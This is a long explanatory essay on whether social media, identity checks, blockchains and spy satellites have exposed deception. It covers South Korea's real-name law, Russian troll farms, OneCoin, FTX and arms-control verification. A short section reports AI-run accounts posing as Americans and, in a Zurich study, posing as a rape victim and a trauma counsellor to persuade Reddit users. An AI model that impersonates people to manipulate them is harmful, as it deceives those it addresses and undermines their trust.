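But showing different sides of oneself is usually secrecy at most, not deception. In *Actually, having one Identity for yourself is a Breaching Experiment* (2010), the sociologist Kieran Healy objected that living with one identity would be a "breaching experiment", in which someone breaks an everyday social rule to see how people react. He wrote that some readings would make Zuckerberg's remark true, but only trivially.

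### The Twitter revolution

Other people expected social media to expose governments. In June 2009 Iranians held mass protests over a presidential election they believed the authorities had rigged, and Western commentators called it a Twitter revolution. The British prime minister, Gordon Brown, told the *Guardian* that week that there could not be another Rwanda, because news of the killing would come out so fast that public opinion would force governments to act. In February 2011, as Egypt's president fell from power, Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who had helped organise the protests through a Facebook page, said on CNN that giving a society the internet was enough to liberate it.

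Iran's government crushed the protests, and the president stayed in office. By one count, fewer than 20,000 Twitter accounts listed Iran as their location, and many of the tweets that foreigners read were in English and came from abroad. The authorities also used the internet to post photographs of demonstrators and ask the public to identify them.

Egypt is a better case for the optimists because social media helped expose a police lie there. But Facebook's real-name rule, which was meant to make people honest, nearly silenced one of the pages exposing it. Ghonim named his page after Khaled Said, a young man whom police officers had beaten to death in Alexandria in 2010. The police said he had choked on a packet of drugs, but a photograph of his battered face spread online and made that very hard to believe. Ghonim ran the page under a false name for his own safety, and in November 2010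 Facebook took it down for breaking the rule. Facebook restored it only after an Egyptian woman living in the United States lent it her name.

Egypt's army took power in 2013, and the government has since jailed people for what they post. Ghonim said in a 2015 talk that he had been wrong. Brown's forecast failed as well. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Reports and pictures reached the world within days, but no government stopped the expulsion. Army officers had been spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, partly through pages that posed as fan sites for pop stars.

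### South Korea's real-name law

A national law requiring identity checks online took effect in South Korea in July 2007. Malicious online comments had been blamed for several celebrity suicides, and politicians of both main parties wanted to curb abuse and false rumours, according to Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. The Constitutional Court of Korea ended the law in 2012, and its ruling, translated as *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), describes how the law worked.

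Anyone who wanted to post on a large website first had to prove who they were. Most sites checked the person's name and resident registration number, a national identity number, with a credit agency. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep their details until six months after the post came down. The law at first covered portals and video sites with at least 300,000 users a day and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

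The law differed from Facebook's rule because readers never saw the real name. It tested whether people behave better when the police can trace them. Researchers also measured abuse rather than lying, so the results are only indirect evidence about Zuckerberg's claim.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, searched two political forums for 34 swear words. On a portal where people used nicknames, the share of posts containing one fell from 5.16 percent in the 60 days before the law to 3.71 percent in the 60 days after. The share had risen over the same months of the previous year. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, it hardly changed. So the law probably reduced swearing for a while. It is less clear why, since most big sites already checked identities at sign-up and existing members had nothing new to do. The law may have reminded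 them that they could be traced.

Other evidence is less favourable. The Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9 percent, according to Poynter (2012), citing TechCrunch. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during an election campaign in April 2012, when the law was close to ending and many sites had stopped applying it. On sites that still checked identities, 18.1 percent of comments were abusive, against 11.5 percent elsewhere. Only five sites still checked, and 71 people wrote nearly half of the comments on them, so the study is poor evidence that identity checks made anyone ruder, but it does make a large benefit unlikely.

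The same study contains the best support for Zuckerberg's view. When commenters logged in through a social media account, which let readers click through to their profile, 10.7 percent of their comments were abusive, compared with 17 percent of other comments. Being visible to friends may restrain people more than being traceable by the police. But people who choose to link their profile may also be politer to begin with, and less abuse does not necessarily mean less lying.

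The law also caused harm that its supporters had underestimated. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users, in a country of some 50 million people, from the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The stolen data included names, passwords, phone numbers and national identity numbers, according to Associated Press' *SKorea* (2011). Anyone with a stolen name and number could now pass the identity check as somebody else. In August Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011) reported that the government would go ahead with plans to scrap the system.

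In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. It found that the police could usually trace offenders by other means, such as IP addresses, and that users were moving to foreign sites and social networks, which the law did not cover. YouTube had turned off uploads for its Korean setting in 2009, but users could choose another country to avoid the law (Open Net, *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012*, 2023). The Court has since allowed a narrower version, ruling five to four that public bodies may require identity checks on their own message boards. Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* compares the two decisions.

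Identity checks have returned elsewhere to keep children off some sites, and they again put users' personal data at risk of hacking. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had gained access to a contractor's files and might have seen identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

### Fake Americans

Outside South Korea, a person opening an account usually needed only a name, a picture and an email address or phone number, all of which a liar can supply. In the first three months of 2019, Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts, almost equal to its number of monthly users. It caught most of them within minutes, but estimated that about 5 percent of its active accounts were still fake.

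Platforms also help fake accounts find an audience by ranking posts largely on engagement, meaning how likely people are to click, comment or share. An unknown account can therefore reach millions with a post that provokes a strong reaction. From 2017, Facebook's formula counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. Its data scientists found in 2019 that posts attracting many angry faces were unusually likely to contain misinformation, and the company cut the reaction's weight to zero the next year.

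Ranking is only part of the explanation. In an experiment around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw more material from untrustworthy sources than those with the ranked feed, though still not much. Facebook's temporary measures against misinformation at the time may have made the ranked feed look better than usual.

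The best-documented user of both openings is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that paid staff to pose as Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, a bipartisan report released in October 2019, found that the agency worked to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton at the Kremlin's direction. Early press coverage concentrated on its advertisements, which cost about $100,000 over two years. But the agency was spending about $1.25 million a month, and most of its output was unpaid: 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets.

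Much of this material did not mention the election. The staff built followings around race, immigration and gun rights, and they targeted African Americans more than any other group. One Facebook page, Blacktivist, drew 11.2 million engagements. Once people trusted a page, the staff asked them to do things offline. Some Americans signed petitions or taught self-defence classes, and Trump campaign workers helped with rallies, without knowing who was asking. The agency was more active after the vote, and its Instagram activity more than tripled.

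Facebook's real-name rule was in force throughout the Russian influence operation around the 2016 US election. It did little good, because readers could not see who ran a page, and the people running the pages used invented or stolen American identities. A few days after the election, Mark Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the result. Facebook disclosed the Russian accounts ten months later. The Senate Intelligence Committee relied on the social media companies to find the accounts, and it acknowledged that nobody knew the full extent of the operation.

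It is much harder to show that the agency changed any votes. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked a survey of about 1,500 Americans to the tweets each could have seen in 2016. One percent of users, most of them already strong Republicans, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's tweets. The researchers found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. The study covered only Twitter, while Blacktivist and the agency's most popular accounts were on Facebook and Instagram. The agency did deceive millions of people into believing they were dealing with fellow Americans.

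### How false news spread

In the 2010s, people often replied that open networks correct themselves because someone will point out a lie. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral tested something close to this in *The spread of true and false news online* (*Science*, 2018). They took the rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and traced them through Twitter from 2006 to 2017 by looking for replies that linked to a fact-check. This gave them about 126,000 chains of retweets by some three million people.

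False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1 percent of retweet chains for false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, even after allowing for how active, established and widely followed the original account was. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so the difference came from people. The researchers suspected that people shared false stories more because they were novel, since these stories were less like what users had recently seen and drew more replies expressing surprise.

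Fact-checkers seldom check true stories that nobody doubts, so the study compares false rumours with true ones that sounded doubtful and leaves out most ordinary news. To test for this bias, three students checked another 13,240 chains that no fact-checker had covered, and found a nearly identical pattern. Twitter funded the work and supplied the data. The researchers made no claim about intent, so their false news includes honest mistakes as well as lies.

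Later work supports the main finding but suggests a simpler explanation. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false stories from the same data that had reached equal numbers of people, and could no longer tell them apart by the shape of their spread (Stanford News, 2021). False news seems to travel by the same routes as true news, but each reader is more likely to pass it on. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) also found false rumours more viral on average. The result may not hold everywhere, since an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones got more shares on average. Vosoughi and colleagues discuss that study in a footnote, but thought it too small and too early to be conclusive.

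### Zuckerberg changes course

In *A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking*, published on 6 March 2019, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would move towards private, encrypted messages that disappear. He wrote that users should be able to post freely without fearing that old material would be used against them. Nine years earlier he had expected people to stop keeping parts of their lives separate, but the new plan would help them do exactly that. Abril (2019) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Improve Facebook Privacy* that the promise resembled earlier ones, and Zuckerberg himself admitted that many people doubted it. In December 2023 Facebook made end-to-end encryption, which hides messages even from the company, the default for personal chats on Messenger.

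Mark Zuckerberg expected the habit of presenting different images to different people to end "pretty quickly", but well over a decade later people still do it, often on several apps at once. There is no good evidence that Facebook made its users more honest.

### AI personas and account locations

The Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of employees to write its posts, but AI can now do most of that work. In July 2024 the US Justice Department moved against 968 X accounts that a Russian operation had created with AI software, some of them posing as Americans. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, under personas that included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, they were three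 to six times as persuasive as human commenters. Nobody on the forum appears to have exposed them before the researchers told the moderators, and the team dropped its plans to publish after an outcry. The result comes from one forum whose members want to be persuaded, but it shows that an AI persona can pass as human in a long argument.

In November 2025, X began displaying the country or region where each account is based, when it joined and how often it has changed its name, in an attempt to expose impostors. Users soon found that many popular accounts supporting Trump's movement were based abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, had traced several supposedly American accounts to Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. These accounts had spread false claims, including one that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a presidential debate. Some of the people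 running them may simply have wanted money, since X shares revenue with popular accounts (Axios, *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S*, 2025).

The location display made deception harder, but it is easy to get round because X infers location from where a user often connects, which a VPN can disguise. Alexios Mantzarlis, a misinformation researcher at Cornell Tech, told Broadband Breakfast's *X's New Feature Raises Questions About Foreign Origins of U.S. Political Accounts* that the display's usefulness "probably peaks now", because "bad actors will adapt". The display can also endanger honest people. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warned that it could help governments pursue critics abroad. X accepted a similar argument for government accounts, which it exempted to protect leaders from terrorism, according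 to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*.

### What the platforms exposed

Social media have done the most against official lies by circulating pictures that strangers can check. In July 2018 a video spread online of soldiers shooting two women and two small children. Cameroon's government called it fake news, but arrested seven soldiers a few weeks later. BBC Africa Eye, an investigative team, then worked out where and when the killings happened. It matched the line of mountains behind the soldiers to a ridge in northern Cameroon, used satellite pictures to find which years the buildings in the video were standing, and calculated the time of year from the shadows. In 2020 a military court jailed four of the soldiers for ten years.

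This is verification in the strict sense, because anyone with the video and the satellite images can repeat the steps without trusting the BBC. Bellingcat, a group that began as amateurs working from their own computers, used similar methods after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Russia denied any part in it. Bellingcat collected photographs and videos that local people had posted of a missile launcher on the road, and compared its dents and markings with pictures of Russian army convoys, including some that soldiers had posted. In 2018 an international team of prosecutors also concluded that the launcher belonged to a Russian brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence.

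Russia has never handed them over or admitted its role. In 2019 it banned soldiers from carrying smartphones on duty and from posting about their service, but many still did both after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

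## Blockchains

Anyone can repeat Bellingcat's checks on the missile launcher, so nobody has to trust the group. Blockchain supporters hoped to give ordinary records the same advantage. If many strangers held matching copies of a ledger, people would no longer have to trust the bank, clerk or company that had kept the only copy.

### The trust machine

On 31 October 2015 *The Economist* put the blockchain on its cover as "The Trust Machine". The article said the blockchain lets people who neither know nor trust each other agree on who owns what, and called it "a way of making and preserving truths". Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a former IBM executive who quoted the article on his blog, expected blockchains to spread from money to land, passports and birth certificates.

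Don Tapscott, a Canadian business writer, and his son Alex went further the following May. *Here's Why Blockchains Will Change the World* (Tapscott and Tapscott, 2016), an extract from their book, called the technology "a platform for everyone to know what is true". They limited this claim to "structured recorded information", but their examples went beyond it. They imagined a shopper learning where the meat in a hamburger really came from, and an aid worker finding out who owned which plot after an earthquake. Library catalogues still carry the blurb of the book, *Blockchain revolution* (Tapscott and Tapscott, 2016), which says "we will not need to trust each other in the traditional sense".

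Companies made narrower promises. In May 2015 a Texas start-up, Factom, was reported to be putting Honduras's land registry on a blockchain. In 2018 IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk announced TradeLens, a platform for container shipping paperwork. IBM (2021) said it would foster "greater collaboration and trust across the global supply chain". Aid start-ups told donors they would be able to see where their money went.

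None of these forecasts had a deadline, and some of the forecasters had something to sell. There were also early doubters. Constellation Research's *The Economist's take on blockchain* (2015) reproduces a letter, written the day after the cover appeared but never printed, pointing out that the inventor of the blockchain had designed it only to stop people spending the same electronic cash twice.

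### How a blockchain resists tampering

Digital money is easy to copy, so a cheat could send the same coin to two people. Banks prevent this by keeping track of everyone's balance. Bitcoin, which began running in January 2009, was the first system to prevent it without a bank. Its inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, combined four steps.

1. **Signatures.** Each owner has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see. The owner signs a payment with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.
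2. **Hashes.** A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint.
3. **Linked blocks.** Computers on the network gather recent payments into a block and include the hash of the block before it. If someone alters an old payment, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in the next block. The forger has to redo the next block, which changes its hash too, and so on up to the present.
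4. **Agreement.** Redoing a block is expensive. Computers called miners compete to find a number that, when they add it to the block, gives a hash below a set target. They can only guess, and it takes the whole network about ten minutes to find one. The winner earns new coins. All the other computers check the block, and they accept whichever chain took the most work to build.

A forger therefore has to rebuild the chain faster than everyone else extends it. Suppose the forger controls a share q of the computing power and honest miners control the rest, p. Let a be the chance that a forger who is one block behind ever catches up. With probability q, the forger finds the next block and catches up. Otherwise, an honest miner finds it, and the forger is two blocks behind and has to make up one block twice.

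a = q + p × a²

If a forger controls a share q of the computing power and honest participants control a larger share p, the forger's chance of ever making up z blocks is (q/p)^z. A forger with a tenth of the power who starts six blocks behind has a chance of (0.1/0.9)^6, or about one in 530,000. With half the power or more, the forger is certain to catch up eventually. Attackers have rewritten records this way on smaller networks. In August 2020, attackers who had rented computing power rewrote parts of Ethereum Classic, a minor cryptocurrency, three times.

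Most blockchains that companies and governments have tried don't use miners. A group of known organisations runs the computers, and a block counts once enough of them approve it. This is cheaper and faster than mining, but the record's safety depends on how independent the members are of each other. If one company runs all the computers, it can rewrite the ledger.

Even a large public network depends on the unproven assumption that nobody can forge signatures or find matching hashes. Someone who could forge signatures could spend other people's coins, and someone who could produce matching hashes at will might be able to alter old records without breaking the chain. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two AI companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the statement named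 no algorithm and did not mention blockchains.

### A crate of fish

Suppose a skipper catches tuna in a marine reserve, where fishing is illegal, and lands it in a crate with a numbered tag. On a blockchain that tracks seafood, he records the tuna in that crate as caught the same morning in legal waters 200 kilometres away. The computers on the network then check the entry.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
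| Does the signature match the skipper's key? | Yes |
| Has he filled in every field? | Yes |
| Is the crate number new? | Yes |
| Did he catch the fish where he claims? | No computer on the network can check |

The network accepts the entry and stores it. A haulier, an importer and a supermarket add their own entries, and each is accurate. A customer who scans the code on the packet sees a complete, signed history, and every copy of the ledger records the fish as legal.

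If the importer later tries to change the landing date, the hashes won't match and the other members will reject the change. The ledger can therefore show that nobody has altered the skipper's entry since he made it, but it can't show that the entry was true. The tag has a similar problem, because someone can move it to a different crate.

Programmers call any source that supplies a blockchain with facts about the outside world an oracle. The ledger can't check those facts, so its users have to trust the oracle. This is known as the oracle problem. Bitcoin mostly avoids it because a bitcoin exists only as entries on the ledger, so any computer on the network can work out whether Alice still has a coin to spend. Fish, houses and food parcels exist outside the ledger, so a blockchain that tracks them has to rely on an oracle.

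Land registries have the same problem. Attraverso (2017), a law blog, discussed a Swedish plan to record property sales on a blockchain. A buyer could be confident that nobody had tampered with the records, but would still have to trust that the registry had decided the title correctly and that the official was authorized to make the entry.

The fishery could reduce the problem by fitting a satellite tracker to the boat, testing the fish's DNA or sending an inspector to the dock. It could also ask several independent people to report the same fact, and make each leave a deposit that they lose if the others contradict them. These measures can work, but then the tracker or the inspector does the verification, and the results would be just as informative in an ordinary database. Signed records of where images come from have the same limitation, since a signature can't show that a scene wasn't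 staged.

The ledger does help in the fish case, because it records the skipper's lie with a date and his signature, and he can't revise it when an investigator turns up. If he has a quota of 300 crates and enters 400, anyone can see that he exceeded it. Of the five conditions, a blockchain helps most with the third, that the record reaches someone independent of the deceiver. It doesn't help with the second, that the signal tracks the truth, which most of the promised uses depended on.

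### Forty-three projects

In 2018 three specialists in evaluating aid programmes, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, searched the internet for uses of blockchains in international development. They found 43, many described with grand claims. *Blockchain Use Case Failure* (Vota, 2018) quotes them as finding "no documentation or evidence" of the results. They then contacted several of the firms by email, by phone and in person, but none would share data on its programme's results. They remarked that the industry promised transparency but was itself opaque.

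Vota's headline, "43 Projects and Zero Impact Found", spread widely, and Burg objected in the comments beneath it. He wrote that the three had wanted to show aid workers how to plan for gaps in their knowledge, and that they "did not debunk anything". He had a point, because a search that finds no evidence of results doesn't show that there were none, especially when most projects were only a year or two old. But a firm with good results would have had a strong reason to publish them.

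Some of the projects were hardly blockchains at all. The writer David Gerard found that a widely publicised World Food Programme scheme ran on a private network whose only member was the programme itself. Other agencies joined later, which made a shared ledger more useful. FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018) described several guides for deciding whether an organisation needs a blockchain, and noted that in most cases they recommended a simpler, central database.

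Five years later the evidence had not improved much. Frontier Tech Hub's *Blockchain for International Development and Humanitarian Use Cases* (2023), which British aid paid for, examined 15 pilots and still called the use of blockchains in aid "poorly documented". It ranked trust as the most important benefit, but it relied mainly on interviews, surveys and documents from the pilots, nine of which the Hub had funded. The Hub's summary of its work, *Blockchain for Social Impact*, reported limited evidence of value at scale, "with some notable exceptions", and warned about faulty data on a ledger that nobody can change.

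### TradeLens

TradeLens had far more money and far better-known backers. Exporters, ports, customs offices and shipping lines each keep their own documents on a shipping container's journey, and the platform was meant to give them one shared set. Several of Maersk's largest competitors signed up, including the German line Hapag-Lloyd and Japan's Ocean Network Express.

On 29 November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, their blockchain platform. A Maersk executive said in the company's statement that the platform worked, but that "full global industry collaboration has not been achieved" and TradeLens had therefore not become commercially viable. It was due to go offline by the end of March 2023.

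TradeLens failed because too few companies joined. Nobody had broken its ledger or found false entries in it. One likely reason companies stayed out is that Maersk, one of its owners, was the biggest competitor of many firms it needed. China's COSCO, another of the largest shipping lines, backed a rival network. Companies had to trust Maersk and IBM with their data before they could use a technology meant to let them cooperate without trusting each other.

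Even with more members, TradeLens would not have ensured that cargo declarations were true. Shippers sometimes list dangerous chemicals as harmless goods to avoid higher charges, and ships have caught fire as a result. TradeLens could have delivered a false declaration to every port on the route quickly and unaltered.

### A land registry in Honduras

*Honduras to use Bitcoin Blockchain tech to run its land registry* (SiliconANGLE, May 2015) reported that the Honduran government had announced a deal with two Texas companies, Factom and Epigraph. Factom's president, Peter Kirby, told Reuters that bureaucrats had got into the country's land database and given themselves beachfront properties. A blockchain is well suited to exposing that kind of fraud, which involves altering records that were once correct. If outsiders had held copies of the records, they could have seen the change.

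Doubts soon arose about whether the partnership with the government existed. In December Factom described the project as "stalled", according to CoinDesk's *Blockchain Land Title Project 'Stalls' in Honduras*. SiliconANGLE's *Factom’s Blockchain Land Registry Tool trial stalls* (2015) blamed Honduran politics. *Is Blockchain Hashing an Effective Method for Electronic Governance?* (2018) listed the project as "eventually discontinued". If Kirby was right about the beach properties, the project needed the cooperation of an administration in which some officials profited from the old system. That may not be why it failed, but it would be an obstacle to any similar project.

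Other registries got little further. *Constraints and Benefits of the Blockchain Use for Real Estate* (2020) reported that Bitland, a project in Ghana, had never met its goal of registering land. In Chicago, the start-up Velox.re tested a property transfer outside the official registry and then abandoned that work. The Republic of Georgia launched a system, but it was centralised. The examples of property registration in *Blockchain Technology for Public Services* (2026), from Kazakhstan and Australia, were still researchers' proposals.

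The Center for Global Development's *Blockchain and Economic Development* warned that the main obstacles to secure property rights, digital identity and transparent aid often lay outside the technology. For example, a country where half the plots have no agreed owner needs surveyors and courts to settle ownership before a tamper-proof list of owners would be useful.

*The Economist*'s forecast was partly right. For well over ten years, strangers have agreed on who owns which bitcoins without a central record-keeper, but this is a much narrower use than the magazine's writers had in mind. The promises about food, land and aid have failed, unless one excuses them because the systems were never widely used.

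### OneCoin and FTX

In June 2016, a month after the Tapscotts' book came out, Ruja Ignatova told a cheering crowd at Wembley Arena in London that within two years nobody would talk about Bitcoin. She was selling OneCoin, a currency she and her partner Karl Sebastian Greenwood had launched from Bulgaria in 2014. Buyers earned commission for recruiting other buyers, and the scheme took in more than $4 billion.

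OneCoin had no working public blockchain. The company claimed to have a private one, but its coins were numbers in a database it controlled, and it set the price, raising it from €0.50 to almost €30. In the autumn of 2016 a recruiter offered Bjørn Bjercke, a Norwegian developer, a well-paid job building a blockchain for a company that already had a cryptocurrency. Bjercke worked out that it was OneCoin, turned the job down and warned the public.

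Anyone could have exposed OneCoin by asking to see the ledger, and some people did ask, but most buyers did not know to. They had heard that blockchain records could not be falsified, and Ignatova exploited that reputation without using the technology, much as an examiner can get a confession with an unplugged polygraph. She disappeared in October 2017 and is on the FBI's Ten Most Wanted Fugitives list. A New York judge sentenced Greenwood to 20 years in prison in 2023.

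FTX, an exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019, did use real blockchains. Customers sent it coins, and anyone could watch them arrive in the company's wallets. But FTX kept the balances it showed customers, and its record of what it owed, in a private database. A secret exemption in the software let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, run its account billions of dollars below zero, in effect spending customers' deposits.

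A public ledger can show what an exchange holds, but not whether it is solvent, because that also depends on its debts. This weakness became clear in November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked balance sheet from Alameda, a trading firm tied to the exchange FTX. Much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw from FTX, which filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023, and he was later sentenced to 25 years in prison.

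Several exchanges responded by publishing "proof of reserves". They list their wallets and publish a hash built from all their customers' balances, so each customer can check that the total includes their balance. This is an improvement, but an exchange can still leave out a bank loan or borrow coins for the day of the count.

Both frauds depended on people handing their money to a company, which Bitcoin was designed to make unnecessary. Most people do so because keeping their own private key is risky. Anyone who loses the key loses the coins for good, because no bank can restore access.

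### Following stolen coins

In August 2016 a hacker stole 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. The network processed the theft as ordinary payments, because a valid signature shows only that someone used the right key. But the hacker couldn't erase the payments, and for more than five years anyone could see that most of the coins were still where he had sent them.

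Investigators traced the stolen bitcoin that had been moved, using a ledger the thief could not erase. A blockchain identifies users by address, a string of characters that need not be linked to a name, so investigators had to match addresses to accounts at exchanges that had checked their customers' identities. The trail led to a New York couple, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan. Agents with a warrant searched Lichtenstein's online storage and decrypted a file of private keys, and in February 2022 the Justice Department announced that it had seized about 94,000 of the stolen bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion. Lichtenstein later admitted the hack.

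The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was much bigger, and the thieves moved much faster. It happened on or about 29 October 2026 (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Within days the FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor and published a list of the group's addresses. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) put the loss at more than $6.3 billion, of which about $3 billion had been frozen, according to blockchain security experts.

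Here too the ledger revealed the theft but did not stop it. Freezing money also requires a company that can refuse a payment. Several platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not block transactions, so decentralisation, which was supposed to make trusted middlemen unnecessary, also protected the thieves.

The thieves had also adapted to being watched. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains. The money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds, probably by automated software under human supervision. An exchange may check a wallet against a list of suspicious addresses and find nothing wrong, but stolen money can arrive in that wallet hours later.

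Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that the group usually sells what it steals to Chinese money launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. The ledger doesn't record the sale, so people who think they are still watching North Korea move the coins are watching the launderers.

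## Satellites and arms control, a forecast that partly came true

Satellites can help check claims that a blockchain only records, such as where a skipper caught his fish. From the early 1960s, American and Soviet satellites photographed the other country's missile bases, and from 1972 the two governments used the pictures to check that both were keeping their arms control agreements. This is the best evidence that forecasts about technology reducing secrecy can come true, although the original forecast was more modest than most.

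### Open Skies

In July 1955 US President Dwight Eisenhower met the Soviet, British and French leaders in Geneva. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their armed forces and let each other's aircraft photograph whatever they liked. He expected this to reduce the danger of surprise attack, relax tension and make a fuller inspection system easier to achieve. He admitted that nobody had found an inspection method that would "make certain of the elimination of nuclear weapons".

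Eisenhower presented his proposal for openness with a small deception. He told the meeting that he had been searching his heart and mind for something to say, as if the idea had only just come to him. The day before, his secretary of state, Dulles (1955), had drafted the *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, which instructed officials in Washington not to hint that the move was "premeditated and prearranged".

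Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin replied with an older Soviet proposal for control posts at large ports and railway junctions, according to an American chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. In December the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both plans, but in February 1956 Bulganin again refused aerial inspection.

The Soviet leaders had good reason to refuse because they were weaker than they looked. At an air display in 1955, they appear to have flown the same ten bombers past the stand several times in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains how this misled American analysts. They thought they had seen at least 20 working aircraft and, allowing for others under repair, estimated a fleet of up to 40. Americans then overestimated Soviet production and began to worry about a "bomber gap".

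### The missile gap

A "missile gap" followed the bomber gap. In 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, the Soviet Union would have on launchers by mid-1961. The table shows their figures, taken from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the joint estimate from September 1961.

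| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The highest estimate came from the service that would operate the American missiles built in response, and the lowest came from the services competing with it for money. The estimates could differ by a factor of four because the services had so little evidence. U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union before a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960.

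In August 1960 the United States recovered film from Corona, its first successful spy satellite. The satellite dropped the film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught by its parachute. The first mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Later missions photographed the places where analysts had expected to find missile bases, and most had none. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the September 1961 estimate since declassified and published by the State Department, attributed its "sharp downward revision" to new information. Some of that information came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, rather than from Corona. Historians now put the real number of deployed Soviet long-range missiles at about four.

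So satellite photographs did end an important deception without the consent of the people being watched. But only one government learned the truth from them. The American public learned that there was no missile gap when an official announced it in a speech that October, and the photographs stayed secret for more than 30 years.

### Counting silos

In May 1972 the two governments signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against such missiles. The ABM Treaty eventually limited each side to a single site with no more than 100 launchers (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), set three rules on checking compliance, and the ABM Treaty repeated them.

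1. Each side would verify the agreement with its own "national technical means", a phrase that covered satellites, radar and radio interception.
2. Neither side would interfere with the other's means of verification.
3. Neither would use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. This did not oblige either side to change its existing construction practices, so work that already took place under a roof could stay there.

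Checking the rules by satellite depended on what the governments had chosen to limit. A missile silo took many months to dig, needed roads, fences and heavy machinery, and couldn't be moved afterwards, so a satellite that missed it under cloud one week could photograph it the next. By October 1972, when the agreements took effect, American analysts had counted 1,527 operational Soviet ICBM launchers, according to a declassified estimate on The Black Vault, an archive of government documents. Eleven years earlier, when the force was much smaller, official estimates had ranged from "a few" to 125.

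Satellite photographs showed how many silos each country had, but not how many warheads were inside the missiles. Both countries began fitting several warheads to each missile, which was legal, so the number of warheads rose steeply while the number of launchers stayed the same. In the next treaty, signed in 1979, negotiators agreed that if either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them.

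The ABM Treaty also set up a commission where each side could ask about what it had seen the other doing. In the 1970s Soviet delegates complained about shelters over American silos. The Americans replied that the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but later made them smaller.

In 1983, American satellites photographed the most serious violation, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The Soviet government maintained that this one was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit until 1989 that it broke the treaty.

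### Inspectors at the factory gate

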